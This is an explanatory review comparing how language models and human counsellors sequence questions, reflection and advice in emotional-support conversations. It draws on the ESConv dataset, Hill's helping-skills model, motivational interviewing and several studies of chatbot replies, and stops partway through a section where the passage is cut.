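# How language models order questions, comfort and advice in emotional-support conversations, compared with human counselling

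## Support strategies, stages and ways to measure their order

Emotional support is talk that aims to lower a person's distress and help them deal with its cause. Friends, volunteers and counsellors give it, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, now do too. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a journal study which found that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) says that 27% of adult internet users in the United States have significant emotional or social interactions with such models. To compare the order in which models ask questions, comfort and advise with the order human helpers follow,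 researchers need terms for the strategies and stages of support and some simple calculations.

Suppose a woman writes: "They let me go on Friday. Eleven years. I keep waking at four and doing sums about the rent." One supporter asks, "What have the days been like since then?" She answers that she hasn't told her husband, and that she leaves the house every morning as if for work. The supporter writes, "That sounds lonely, and frightening too," and waits for her next reply before asking, "Would it help to work out how you might tell him?" Another supporter answers her first message with a plan: "Sorry to hear that. Apply for unemployment benefit this week, update your CV, and go through the budget with your husband." The plan seems sensible, but she can't follow the last step because her husband doesn't know. The example favours the patient supporter, but a different person might have wanted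 only the benefit form.

The woman in this example is the seeker, the person who brings a problem and wants support. The supporter is the human or model that replies to her. A turn is one complete message by either party. A strategy is what part of a supporter's turn does for the seeker, such as asking, reassuring or suggesting; papers also call strategies moves, tactics or behaviours. A stage is a part of the conversation with its own aim. Over three turns, the first supporter asked a question, reflected her feelings and then made a suggestion. Premature advice is advice given before the supporter has learned anything about the seeker's situation or feelings, such as the three suggestions in the other supporter's first turn.

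### Eight strategies and three stages

The list of strategies most used in this research comes from *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021). The paper introduced ESConv, a collection of 1,053 written conversations in which one paid online worker described a real problem and another gave support. Supporters first had to pass a tutorial, and only 425 of 5,449 applicants did. Before writing each message, the supporter picked a strategy from the list. The table shows the eight strategies, example lines that a supporter might write to the woman above, and each strategy's share of ESConv's supporter messages.

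| Strategy | What it does | Example | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks for information that helps the seeker set out the problem | "What happened on Friday?" | 20.9% |
| Restatement | Puts the seeker's account more briefly | "So the rent is due and nobody at home knows." | 5.9% |
| Reflection of feelings | Names and describes what the seeker feels | "You sound scared, and worn out from hiding it." | 7.8% |
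| Self-disclosure | Shares a similar experience or emotion | "I lost a job at forty and felt ashamed for months." | 9.4% |
| Affirmation and reassurance | Affirms strengths and encourages | "You kept that office running. You will find your feet." | 16.1% |
| Suggestion | Proposes a change without giving orders | "You could tell him tonight, before the next bill comes." | 15.6% |
| Information | Gives facts, opinions or resources | "Some unions give free advice on severance terms." | 6.1% |
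| Other | Exchanges pleasantries, and anything else | "Hello, I'm glad you wrote." | 18.1% |

Restatement and reflection of feelings both show the seeker what the supporter has understood and let her correct any misunderstanding, so "reflection" refers to both from here on. Validation, which means telling the seeker that her feelings or view are understandable ("anyone would be scared"), is not listed separately, so a coder has to code it as a related strategy.

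Other research groups categorise support strategies differently. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) uses ten tactics and keeps validation separate from paraphrasing. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) also uses ten categories, developed with clinical psychologists, but combines reflecting, validating and paraphrasing into one move called shared understanding. *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) lists thirteen behaviours, six of which are kinds of reflection. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark by Laya Iyer and colleagues, has fifteen categories. A supporter who paraphrases in one turn and validates in the next has changed tactic according to *Discourse Diversity* but repeated a move according to *Move by Move*, so the two papers' figures for repetition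 are not directly comparable.

Liu and colleagues arrange their strategies in three stages. In exploration, the supporter learns what the problem is, mostly through questions and restatement. In comforting, the supporter shows empathy and understanding through reflection of feelings, self-disclosure or affirmation. In action, the supporter offers suggestions and information to help the seeker towards next steps. The scheme adapts a counselling model whose middle stage is insight rather than comforting. The stages usually follow this order, and the review *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026) describes the same sequence, but Liu and colleagues told their supporters that a fixed order might not be possible and that they should adjust to the seeker.

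A strategy can also appear outside its usual stage, and a sentence's grammar does not reliably show which strategy it belongs to. For example, "Would it help to work out how you might tell him?" is phrased as a question but makes a suggestion. Baldo and colleagues instruct their coders to label sentences by function rather than form, so a question that tests a rigid belief counts as a challenge. These judgements are difficult. Five licensed psychologists who coded the same human therapy transcripts for the study reached an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Across all the annotated transcripts, they agreed well on inquiry (0.71) and badly on challenge (0.34).

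### Four measures of order

Once every supporter turn is labelled, the order of strategies can be counted. For example, a conversation with six supporter turns might be coded as follows: question; question and reflection; reflection; affirmation and suggestion; suggestion; affirmation. Two of these turns use two strategies, which is fairly common in real data. In *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted 2,525 responses with more than one strategy among ESConv's 13,767.

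The simplest measure is the first-use turn, the number of the supporter turn in which a strategy first appears. In the example, it is 1 for question, 2 for reflection, and 4 for both affirmation and suggestion. Chiu and colleagues measure order this way. For premature advice, the measure shows how long the supporter waited before suggesting something. However, it is undefined for a strategy that never appears, and it ignores the length of the conversation. Turn 4 is late in a conversation of six turns and early in one of thirty. A single wrong label can also distort it. If the coder mistakes a question in the first turn for a suggestion, the first-use turn of suggestion drops from 4 to 1, even if every other label is correct. Such errors are a real risk when software does the coding. The classifier that Chiu and colleagues used for therapist behaviour scored 57.7% on macro-F1, a measure that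 is lowered by both missed and false labels and weighs all behaviours equally.

The share of turns that use a strategy at each point of the conversation gives a steadier picture. If we divide the six turns into thirds, question appears in both turns of the first third and in none after that. Reflection appears in one turn of the first third and one of the second. Suggestion and affirmation each appear in one turn of the second third and one of the last. Liu and colleagues do the same for conversations of any length. They give the k-th of L messages the position k/L, so that 0.5 is always the middle, and compute the mix of strategies in each fifth, with the last message on its own. In ESConv, questions are frequent at the start, suggestions come in later, and affirmation keeps a fairly constant share throughout. One wrong label hardly moves such a curve, because it averages over many conversations.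 But the average can hide differences between supporters. If half of them spread their advice evenly over the first half of the conversation and the others spread theirs evenly over the second, the averaged curve is the same flat line as when everyone advises at random.

The papers use different denominators, which is easy to miss. Liu and colleagues divide by the number of strategy labels, so the shares at any point add up to 100%. Baldo and colleagues report the probability that a turn contains a given move, and because one turn can contain several moves, their figures can add up to more than 100%. In the first third of the example, two of the three labels are "question" and both turns contain a question, so the figure for questions is 67% by the first method and 100% by the second.

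Researchers use transition probabilities to measure which strategies tend to follow which, since neither of the previous measures shows this. A transition probability is how likely the next supporter turn is to contain one strategy, given that the current turn contains another. The example has the following counts.

| This turn contains | Next has question | Next has reflection | Next has affirmation | Next has suggestion |
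|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Reflection | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Affirmation | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Suggestion | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The affirmation in turn 6 does not count as a starting point because no turn follows it. The rows of the table show a conversation that moves from questions to reflection, then from reflection to affirmation and suggestion, and never back. Liu and colleagues counted runs of three strategies in ESConv, and the most frequent (question, affirmation, question) made up just under 2% of all runs. Even the most common human sequence is therefore rare, so any "human order" that researchers extract from such data is a tendency across many different conversations rather than a single script.

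The diagonal of the table shows how often a strategy follows itself. Zhan and colleagues measure this as stickiness, the probability that a strategy used in one supporter turn appears again in the next, or P(T in turn t | T in turn t−1) for a strategy T. In the example, question, reflection and suggestion each have a stickiness of 1/2, and affirmation has 0. Pooling the uses gives one number for the whole conversation. Seven uses have a following turn: question in turn 1, question and reflection in turn 2, reflection in turn 3, affirmation and suggestion in turn 4, and suggestion in turn 5. Three of the seven recur in the next turn, so the pooled stickiness is 3/7, or about 0.43. Averaging the four values gives 3/8 instead, because affirmation then counts as much as the strategies with more uses.

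Zhan and colleagues report a stickiness of 0.27 for human supporters and 0.50 to 0.56 for three older models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B-Chat). This gap is hard to interpret alone because stickiness rises with the number of strategies used per turn. Human turns in their data contain about two of the ten tactics, while replies from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model they tested separately, contain about four and a half. A supporter who chose four or five of the ten tactics at random each turn would score about 0.45, and the small model scored 0.51. Comparing stickiness with how often a strategy appears when the previous turn did not contain it helps account for this. In the six-turn example, the second number is 4 of 13 chances, or 0.31, compared with a stickiness of 0.43, so there is some repetition beyond what the strategy counts alone would produce, but not much. Zhan and colleagues also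 make this comparison and find the two numbers close together for human supporters but far apart for the older models. This is better evidence of habitual repetition by the models than their stickiness scores alone.

### Frequency and order

Frequency is how often a supporter uses a strategy, and order is when they use it. In the six-turn example, all four strategies have the same frequency, since each appears in two turns. If the conversation is reversed, so that it opens with affirmation and suggestion and ends with questions, the frequencies stay the same, but the first suggestion comes in turn 2 and the first question in turn 5. Most counsellors would regard this as a very different conversation. The pooled stickiness is still 3/7, because it measures repetition regardless of direction. Conversely, a supporter who follows the original six turns but includes a question in every turn has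 the same first-use turns as before, but asks questions three times as often.

A model can match human supporters in how often it uses each behaviour but not in the order, or the reverse. Chiu and colleagues compared GPT-3.5, now an old model, with human sessions of motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change and limits unasked advice. Experts had sorted the human sessions into high and low quality. Eight of the model's thirteen behaviours were closer to the low-quality sessions in frequency, but only two were closer to them in when they appeared. This doesn't establish that the model had good timing, because for eight of the thirteen behaviours the test of order found no significant difference from the average human session in either direction. A real difference in order is harder to detect than one in frequency, because a conversation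 has only one first use of each behaviour but many turns in which to count it.

How often a supporter gives advice also affects how early the first advice appears. If a supporter gives advice in each turn with probability p, regardless of the stage of the conversation, the first advice comes on average in turn 1/p. That is turn 5 for a supporter who advises in a fifth of turns and turn 2 for one who advises in half. The second supporter appears to advise earlier by the first-use measure, but the two differ only in how often they advise. A finding that a model "advises too early" may therefore reflect that it advises too often. Dividing a strategy's share at each point of the conversation by its overall share separates timing from frequency. This ratio stays at 1 for a supporter who ignores the stage of the conversation, whatever the value of p, and rises from near zero for one who saves advice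 for the end.

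## What human practice says about order

To judge whether a model advises too early or asks questions for too long, researchers need a human sequence to compare it with. Some take that sequence from counselling textbooks and manuals, some from recordings of skilled counsellors, and some from chats in which people with little or no training try to help. The choice affects the judgement, because a model could advise later than most untrained people do but earlier than a textbook recommends.

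### Hill's helping skills model

By the late 1980s, counselling textbooks divided the helping process into two to nine stages. ESConv's three stages derive from those of Clara Hill, a psychologist who taught helping skills at the University of Maryland. *Training Undergraduate Students to Use Insight Skills* (Hill, Spangler and colleagues, 2014) explains what each of her stages is for and which skills belong to it. The table compares this account with the stages that Liu and colleagues adapted from it.

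| Hill's stage | Purpose | Main skills | Stage in ESConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Build the relationship; help the seeker tell their story and explore thoughts and feelings | Open questions, restatement, reflection of feelings, disclosing similar feelings | Exploration |
| Insight | Help the seeker reach a new understanding of themselves and of the relationship with the supporter | Open questions, challenges, interpretations, disclosing insights, talking about the relationship itself | Comforting |
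| Action | Help the seeker change something | Open questions, information, direct guidance, disclosing strategies that worked | Action |

Suppose the woman who lost her job has said that her husband is kind, and also that he must never find out. In the exploration stage, a supporter would ask more about both statements. In the insight stage, the supporter might put the two side by side and ask what she makes of them. Hill calls this a challenge. In the action stage, they would work out how to tell him.

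Open questions, like self-disclosure, appear in all three rows of the table, so counting questions isn't enough to tell whether a supporter is still exploring. For example, a supporter who asks "What would you say to him first?" near the end of a conversation is well into the action stage.

Hill applies the sequence more strictly to teaching than to helping conversations. Her students learn challenges and interpretations only after the exploration skills, because the harder skills depend on the easier ones. But Hill and colleagues also teach students to use the skills flexibly and pay attention to the seeker's reactions. Hill has since loosened the model further. According to Greer's review of the sixth edition of Hill's textbook (2025), Hill now calls exploration, insight and action goals rather than stages, because she sees helping as a "fluid process". Hill considers exploration the most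 important goal and thinks it matters throughout.

Some computer scientists who borrowed Hill's model treat the order of its stages less flexibly. Liu and colleagues kept Hill's flexibility, but *FiSMiness* (2025), which proposes a method for building emotional-support chatbots, describes their stages simply as "sequential". A test that marks a language model down for every departure from the order of exploration, comforting and action is stricter than Hill was.

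Students seem to learn the exploration skills. In an earlier study that Hill and colleagues summarise, undergraduates who had trained in these skills used them more, talked for less of the session and were rated as more empathic. The sessions were brief and held with classmates, and the study compared students before and after training, not different orders of the same skills. Hill and colleagues also point out that research on helping skills has seldom examined how using a skill relates to the seeker's outcome. The advice to explore first is based more on clinical reasoning and teaching experience than on tests of the sequence.

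### How ESConv's supporters learned their order

Liu and colleagues replaced insight with comforting because insight involves reinterpreting a person's behaviour and feelings, which they considered difficult and risky for inexperienced supporters. They left out Hill's challenges for a similar reason. They wanted to capture support among friends, relatives and peers, rather than professional counselling.

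In the middle stage of Hill's model, the seeker comes to see her problem differently, and the action stage builds on that new view. ESConv replaces this step with empathy and understanding, so the supporter can go on to advice even if the seeker's view has not changed. A language model that matched ESConv's order perfectly would still skip a step that Hill teaches.

ESConv's supporters were also taught an order shortly before their conversations. The tutorial had eleven parts, one for each of the three stages and eight strategies, and each part included a sample conversation and a quiz question. Liu and colleagues observe that the supporters usually asked questions before comforting, as the tutorial had trained them to do. The dataset is therefore good evidence of what people do after a lesson in the three stages, but not of how they would order their support without one.

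The average conversation lasts 22.6 minutes and contains about 14 messages from the supporter, of which three are questions and two are suggestions. The early questions and late suggestions fit the framework, but comforting fits it less well. Its share stays fairly steady throughout the conversation, whereas it should rise in the middle and then fall if comforting were a separate stage.

Seekers in Liu and colleagues' study reported improvement, but we cannot tell whether the order of strategies helped, because no group of supporters used the same strategies in a different order. Seekers rated their distress at 4.04 out of 5 before the conversation and 2.14 after it, and their ratings of the supporter's messages rose from 4.03 in the first third to 4.44 in the last. The improvement is partly a result of how the researchers selected conversations. They collected 2,472, discarded the short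 and unfinished ones, and kept 1,053 of the remaining 1,342, partly on the basis of such ratings. One criterion was a drop in distress of at least one point, although a conversation could qualify without it if it met the others.

### Motivational interviewing and permission to advise

Motivational interviewing, which dates from 1983, is a method for people who feel two ways about a change such as drinking less. William R. Miller, one of its founders, describes engaging, focusing, evoking and planning as its four core processes. The University of Michigan's *Motivational Interviewing Process* (2025) pairs each with a question: "Do you want to work together?" for engaging, "What are we working on?" for focusing, "Whether and why?" for evoking, and "How and when?" for planning. Planning comes after evoking because a plan is of little use to someone who hasn't decided whether she wants the change.

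The practical rules in University at Buffalo's *MI Four Tasks* (2024), a training handout, follow from this. Counsellors should hold off working on how to reach a goal until they understand why the person wants it. They should start planning only when they hear signs that the person is ready, and then ask what ideas the person already has. They should also ask permission before offering information, suggestions or resources. Berg-Smith Training and Consultation's *motivational interviewing aim for change* (2019) suggests wordings such as "Can I share some information with you?", and has the counsellor ask afterwards what thoughts or questions the person has. Advice then comes between two questions, so the person can refuse it beforehand or respond to it afterwards.

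The permission rule requires a counsellor to ask before giving advice, but it doesn't set a turn number. A counsellor could follow the rule by asking permission in the second turn, getting a yes, and giving advice in the third. Another who explored for ten turns and then announced a plan would break it, even though the advice came late. Ranked by first-use turn, the second counsellor would seem more patient. To apply the rule, a coder has to look at what came just before the advice, including the seeker's reply.

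Motivational interviewing also limits questions. SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a US government manual for counsellors, recommends following each open question with at least two reflections, and warns that a run of questions and answers can stall the conversation and reduce rapport. ESConv's supporters sent 3,109 questions and 2,039 restatements or reflections of feelings, or about two reflections for every three questions, which is a third of the recommended minimum. The manual is for professionals who treat substance use, so this gap doesn't mean ESConv's supporters did their task badly. But a model that asked as many questions as they did would seem normal by ESConv's standard while still asking too many by the manual's.

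Assessors of motivational interviewing do not score the order of a session. Using the *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015), they give a random 20-minute segment four overall scores and count particular behaviours. The partnership score partly reflects how the counsellor gives advice. Laying out the plan of action for the seeker is an example of the lowest mark, and adjusting advice to the seeker's input is an example of the highest. The manual has a separate code for persuading with permission. Assessors therefore check whether the seeker had a say in the advice, not how many turns the counsellor waited before giving it.

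Moyers and colleagues caution that their manual may not suit sessions that don't aim at a specific change, and many emotional-support conversations don't. A man whose mother has just died, for example, isn't deciding whether to change something. The rules about permission and reflection still apply to him, but the task of drawing out reasons for change doesn't.

For the aftermath of disasters and other crises, the World Health Organization's guide to psychological first aid for field workers (2011) sets out three principles: look, listen and link. Helpers first look for danger and urgent needs, then ask about the person's concerns and listen, and then link the person with services, information and family. Listening comes before problem-solving here too, except that someone who needs a doctor or a safe place should get that before any talk about feelings. The guide also advises against pressing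 people to describe what happened, so helpers may have to offer practical help without having heard much of the story.

### What skilled counsellors do on video

Guidance describes what counsellors should do, and recordings can show how far they do it. To learn how good listeners use silence, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear You in Silence*, analysed ten counselling videos of 20 to 60 minutes. They found 289 moments at which the listener either paused deliberately or answered at once, and sorted them into eight strategies. The five that matter most for order are these:

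- Resolve: answering a direct request for information or advice without delay.
- Reconfirm: rephrasing something vague and inviting the seeker to say more.
- Recognize: acknowledging the seeker's feelings and reflecting them back.
- Holding: staying silent for 3 to 16 seconds while the seeker is in intense distress, and helping them to calm down.
- Resonate: pausing, then responding with emotion to an emotional story.

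A sixth strategy, Reposition, offers a more hopeful view to someone who feels stuck. Jiang and colleagues calculated the transition probabilities between the strategies. The table compares five of these probabilities with the overall frequency of the second strategy in each pair, and gives the approximate number of cases behind each figure.

| Transition | Probability | Overall share of the second strategy | Cases of the first strategy |
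|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve to Resolve | 0.51 | 0.29 | 84 |
| Reconfirm to Reconfirm | 0.41 | 0.27 | 79 |
| Holding to Recognize | 0.40 | 0.22 | 6 |
| Holding to Resonate | 0.40 | 0.06 | 6 |
| Reposition to Resolve | 0.33 | 0.29 | 12 |

The first two rows are the best supported. Answers tend to follow answers and clarifications tend to follow clarifications, so even skilled listeners stay with one strategy for a while. A model therefore shouldn't be penalized for every repetition.

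Jiang and colleagues put more weight on the two rows about Holding. They describe a natural therapeutic path in which the listener first makes room for the outburst, then turns to validation or shared emotion once it subsides. This is plausible and agrees with what counsellors teach, but the six cases of Holding can't establish it. Five of them come from a single video, and the probability of 0.40 probably represents two cases out of five. Jiang and colleagues also take the last row to mean that people become ready for solutions once the listener has reframed their view. The evidence for this is even weaker, because Resolve follows Reposition hardly more often than it occurs overall.

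The frequency of Resolve is more informative than these paths. It is the most common of the eight strategies, at 29% of the moments, even though the researchers had searched YouTube for "Active Listening Counseling". When a seeker asked "What should I do?", the listeners answered. Such a question presumably gives the permission that motivational interviewing requires, so the practice is compatible with the guidance. The figures don't show whether these answers came early or late in the session. Some of the videos show simulated counselling, which may follow the textbook more closely than an ordinary session would.

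In *Psychotherapy Process in the Exploration Stage*, a master's thesis that Hill supervised, Goates-Jones (2004) found that seekers were more likely to talk about their inner experience after a therapist reflected the seeker's feelings or asked an open question about them. Exploration therefore has a purpose beyond gathering facts, since a supporter who opens with suggestions may never hear that kind of talk. The therapists did not differ significantly in how they responded to different kinds of talk from the seeker, so they may have adapted less to each seeker than Hill's emphasis on flexibility would suggest.

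### What untrained people do, and how coaching changes it

Most emotional support comes from people who have never taken a helping skills course. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 adults in the United States to support a language model playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job or had a relative with cancer. Each participant had three four-minute text conversations. Between conversations, some received feedback from a model acting as a coach, some watched two videos by a human coach, some had both, and a control group had neither. Another model scored how often participants encouraged the character to say more, validated feelings and showed understanding, and how often they gave unsolicited advice, talked about themselves or dismissed feelings. Kumar and colleagues counted advice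 as unsolicited if the participant hadn't first asked whether it was wanted, which is close to the rule in motivational interviewing.

Across all the conversations, 22% of messages fell into a category that combines unsolicited advice, dismissal of feelings and a shift of attention to the supporter. Afterwards, 74% of participants reported that they had encouraged the character to say more "quite a bit" or "very much", while the scoring model found that 18% had done so effectively, so people may skip exploration without noticing.

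Compared with the control group, unsolicited advice fell by 0.57 standard deviations among participants who had the model as a coach, by 0.56 among those who watched the videos, which lasted 92 seconds in total, and by 0.88 among those who had both. The coach also increased how much participants encouraged the character to say more, by 0.59 standard deviations, but the videos increased it by only 0.20. It seems that people can learn to hold back advice from a very short lesson, but need feedback on their own conversations to learn what to do instead.

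These results concern frequency more than order, but one analysis looked for a sequence that opens with sympathy, paraphrasing or validation and continues with advice, information or more paraphrasing. Among participants with the model coach, this sequence occurred in 13.0% of first conversations, 13.9% of second conversations and 12.6% of third conversations, so the coaching left it about as common as before. However, the analysis treated advice and further paraphrasing as equivalent, so these figures would not show whether participants replaced one with the other.

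The design also favoured listening. Kumar and colleagues instructed the model to play people who wanted to feel heard and understood, so advice was unwelcome from the start. The coach gave feedback on the same six behaviours that the scoring model measured, and Hill and colleagues criticise older research on counsellor training for this kind of teaching to the test. Somewhat reassuringly, independent human raters who compared two conversations whose total scores differed by five points picked the higher-scoring one as more empathic 73% of the time. But no single behaviour predicted their choices, so their preference can't be attributed to the smaller amount of advice.

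### How long to explore, and when to return

For overlapping reasons, Hill's model, motivational interviewing and psychological first aid require the supporter to understand something of the person's situation before giving advice. Liu and colleagues warn that a suggestion such as going for a walk to relax may be irrelevant and even offensive if the supporter hasn't first explored the person's situation. SAMHSA reminds counsellors that the seeker is the expert on her own life and that the counsellor's ideas for changing it are probably not the best ones.

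How much understanding is enough remains open. None of these sources sets a minimum number of turns or minutes, and a number taken from one setting would make little sense in another. Four minutes is a whole conversation in the coaching study, less than a fifth of an average one in ESConv, and only the start of an hour-long counselling session. Motivational interviewing comes closest to a usable criterion because it relies on what the seeker says. SAMHSA's examples of readiness include "I'm ready to go to my first AA meeting", and a counsellor who hears something like that can start planning. A grieving person may never say anything similar and may not need a plan.

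Exploration can also go on too long. Gerard Egan, whose textbook *The Skilled Helper* presents another widely taught stage model, told Sugarman in an interview that some instructors never get beyond communication skills. He feared that helpers trained only in the first stage would do only that stage, although much of the benefit comes later, when they help people work out what they want. Egan admitted that he had no studies to support this. His concern still matters when comparing models with counsellors, because a supporter who only asks and reflects would score perfectly on any measure of premature advice.

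The sources give even less detail on when to return to an earlier stage. Liu and colleagues let supporters move between any two stages as the conversation requires, but don't name the signs that should prompt a move. SAMHSA is more specific, saying that the counsellor should change direction or listen more carefully if discord arises. Moyers and colleagues give credit to counsellors who stop trying to educate or direct a person who pushes back. If the woman who lost her job answers a suggestion about telling her husband with "You don't know what he's like", the supporter has a reason to go back to exploring, however early or late in the conversation she says it.

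## The view that models give advice too soon

Critics often say that language models offer solutions before they know enough about the seeker to choose good ones. After a single message, any supporter can only suggest what would work for most people with that problem. The seeker may have already tried it, or may be unable to do it for a reason she hasn't mentioned. She then has to explain why the suggestion won't work instead of going on with her story. A supporter who asks questions first gives advice a turn or two later, but learns which suggestions to leave out.

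Critics who say models give advice too soon usually mean both that models advise too early in a conversation and that they advise too much. The evidence that they advise too much is strong and goes back to 2024. The evidence that they advise too early is more limited, and some of it weakens when we account for how often they give advice.

### Early models against good and poor counsellors

In 2024, Chiu and colleagues compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2, all now obsolete, with 259 expert-rated sessions of motivational interviewing. They instructed each model to act as a professional therapist. In some tests, the model wrote one reply within a real conversation between a counsellor and a client (a human-anchored test). In others, it conducted a whole conversation with a simulated client (a model-led session).

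The human sessions by themselves support the advice to explore first. Good counsellors first reflected their clients' needs 8.8 turns earlier than poor ones did, inner conflicts 8.4 turns earlier, strengths 8.2, emotions 5.3 and the consequences of the client's behaviour 3.8. Problem-solving made up less of what they did, by 9.2 percentage points. However, motivational interviewing teaches counsellors to reflect a lot and advise little. The experts presumably had this in mind when they judged the sessions, so the differences may partly result from judging counsellors by what the method asks for. The study did not look at outcomes, so it doesn't show that the good counsellors' clients did better.

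Three of the models began planning earlier than the average human counsellor, GPT-3.5 by 1.8 turns, GPT-4 by 2.6 and the larger Llama 2 by 3.2. Three of the models were also 1.0 to 2.3 turns late in normalizing, which is close to validation and means telling clients that their feelings are common. Chiu and colleagues conclude that the models' order often resembles that of poor counselling. But the gap is much smaller for problem-solving, the behaviour closest to ordinary advice, which GPT-4 reached 0.5 turns before the average counsellor and the larger Llama 2 reached 0.9 turns before.

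The paper's summary of all thirteen behaviours makes the models' timing look better than its conclusion does. For each model, Chiu and colleagues sorted the behaviours by whether the result was closer to good counselling, closer to poor counselling, or not significantly different from the average. The table converts their percentages into numbers of behaviours.

| Model | Frequency: closer to good | Frequency: closer to poor | Frequency: unclear | Order: closer to good | Order: closer to poor | Order: unclear |
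|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Llama 2-70B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2-13B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

Every model had more results on order that were close to good counselling than to poor counselling. GPT-4 had six close to good and one close to poor. Frequent reflection may explain some of the good results, since a model that reflects in most of its turns will also reflect early. The two GPT models' results on frequency were closer overall to poor counselling than to good, but the Llama models' results were not.

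These counts are hard to reconcile with the paper's text, which describes four of GPT-4's timing results as similar to poor counselling: early planning, early problem-solving, late normalizing and late psychoeducation. Psychoeducation means teaching the client about psychology or how therapy works. Late psychoeducation fits poorly with the claim that the model gives advice too soon, because it means the model explained things later than counsellors did.

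GPT-4's half-turn lead in problem-solving is also smaller than its rate of advice would suggest. Under the original instruction, GPT-4 used problem-solving in 47.6% of its turns, about 32 points more than the average counsellor, whose rate was therefore near 16%. If both had spread their advice evenly, dividing 1 by each rate would put the model's first advice around turn 2 and the counsellors' around turn 6. Frequency alone could therefore have produced a gap of four turns. The estimate is rough, partly because sessions in which a counsellor never used problem-solving have no first-use turn and are left out of the average. But it gives no reason to think that GPT-4 concentrated its advice at the start.

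The study's evidence on how much advice models give is much more convincing. All four models used problem-solving more than the average counsellor, from 8.5 points more for the smaller Llama 2 to 31.9 points more for GPT-4. Poor counsellors exceeded the average by less than 5 points, so every model gave more advice than they did. Three of the models also asked fewer questions about the client's experiences, GPT-4 by 14.2 points. Chiu and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences rewards offering solutions.

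Another result is closer to evidence of premature advice, because it depends on what the client has just said rather than on the turn number. When clients shared a negative emotion, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the larger Llama 2 responded with problem-solving 14 to 18 points more often than the average counsellor. Good counsellors tended to reflect the emotion at such moments. Over whole conversations, however, all four models reflected emotions more than the average counsellor, while poor counsellors did not. So the models did respond to feelings, but they also offered solutions where a good counsellor would often have only reflected the emotion.

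### Therapists and chatbots answering the same messages

A counsellor and a model may behave differently because their clients say different things. To rule this out, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, wrote two scenarios of five or six messages each for both to answer. In one, a man is caught between his girlfriend and his family. In the other, someone describes depression and social anxiety, and then suicidal thoughts. Seventeen licensed therapists typed a reply to each message as if texting a real person, and seven chatbots, in their May 2024 versions, did the same task. Two raters coded every reply. The table shows the average totals per therapist and per chatbot.

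| | Therapists | Chatbots | Chatbots relative to therapists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 392.5 | 1,414.9 | 3.6 times |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 | 2.5 times |
| Requests for elaboration | 6.6 | 3.4 | 0.5 times |
| Psychoeducation | 2.4 | 3.7 | 1.5 times |
| Affirmation | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.9 times |
| Reassurance | 0.2 | 1.6 | 8 times |
| Naming the client's emotions | 1.4 | 1.4 | Equal |

The therapists asked about two questions for every suggestion, while the chatbots asked about one question for every two suggestions. The chatbots made more suggestions because their replies were longer, but length doesn't explain why they asked fewer questions. If their replies were cut to the therapists' length with the same mix, they would contain about two suggestions, compared with the therapists' three, and only one request for elaboration, compared with the therapists' six or seven. The shortage of questions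 is therefore the more robust finding. It also matters more for the criticism that models give advice too soon, because a supporter who has asked and listened can give a good deal of advice without giving it prematurely.

The therapists also read transcripts from three of the chatbots. They liked much of what they read, especially the validation and the reflections, but objected to the advice that followed. "There's so little that we know about the person," one said of the man and his girlfriend, pointing out that the couple might have met last week or three years ago. Another said that if the man came from a family in which the father's word is final, advice to reason with his parents would show him that the chatbot didn't understand his situation, and he might stop talking. Poorly fitting advice can therefore end the exploration that would have improved it.

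The therapists favored gentle, open questions in the first scenario, but not in the second, where the client mentioned suicide. There, they said, they would drop their usual restraint, ask bluntly about plans and means, and tell the person what to do. They faulted the chatbots for being too tentative at that point.

The script was fixed, so the supporter could not learn anything new by asking a question, and a bad suggestion could not change the reply. Scholich and colleagues also counted the strategies over the whole exchange without recording their order. Their study shows which strategies therapists choose for the same material, but not how many turns they wait before advising.

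### Advice in the first reply

In *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures*, Notsu, Ryan and colleagues (2026) examined the first reply, the earliest point at which a supporter can give advice. They tested three much newer models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same models wrote the 54 test messages, which described mild to moderate everyday difficulties and varied in length and in tone, from raw venting to practical requests. Each model then answered every message in a fresh conversation, without being told to act as a therapist. Two coders with clinical training analysed the 162 replies without knowing which model had written each one.

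Of the 162 replies, 89.5% acknowledged or validated the user's experience, 84.6% suggested ways to handle the emotion, 67.3% explained the user's feelings, and 49.4% made practical suggestions. Only 35.2% contained any exploration, which included questions and invitations to reflect. Even if all of those exploratory replies also suggested ways to handle the emotion, another 80 replies, almost half of the total, did so without asking a question or inviting reflection.

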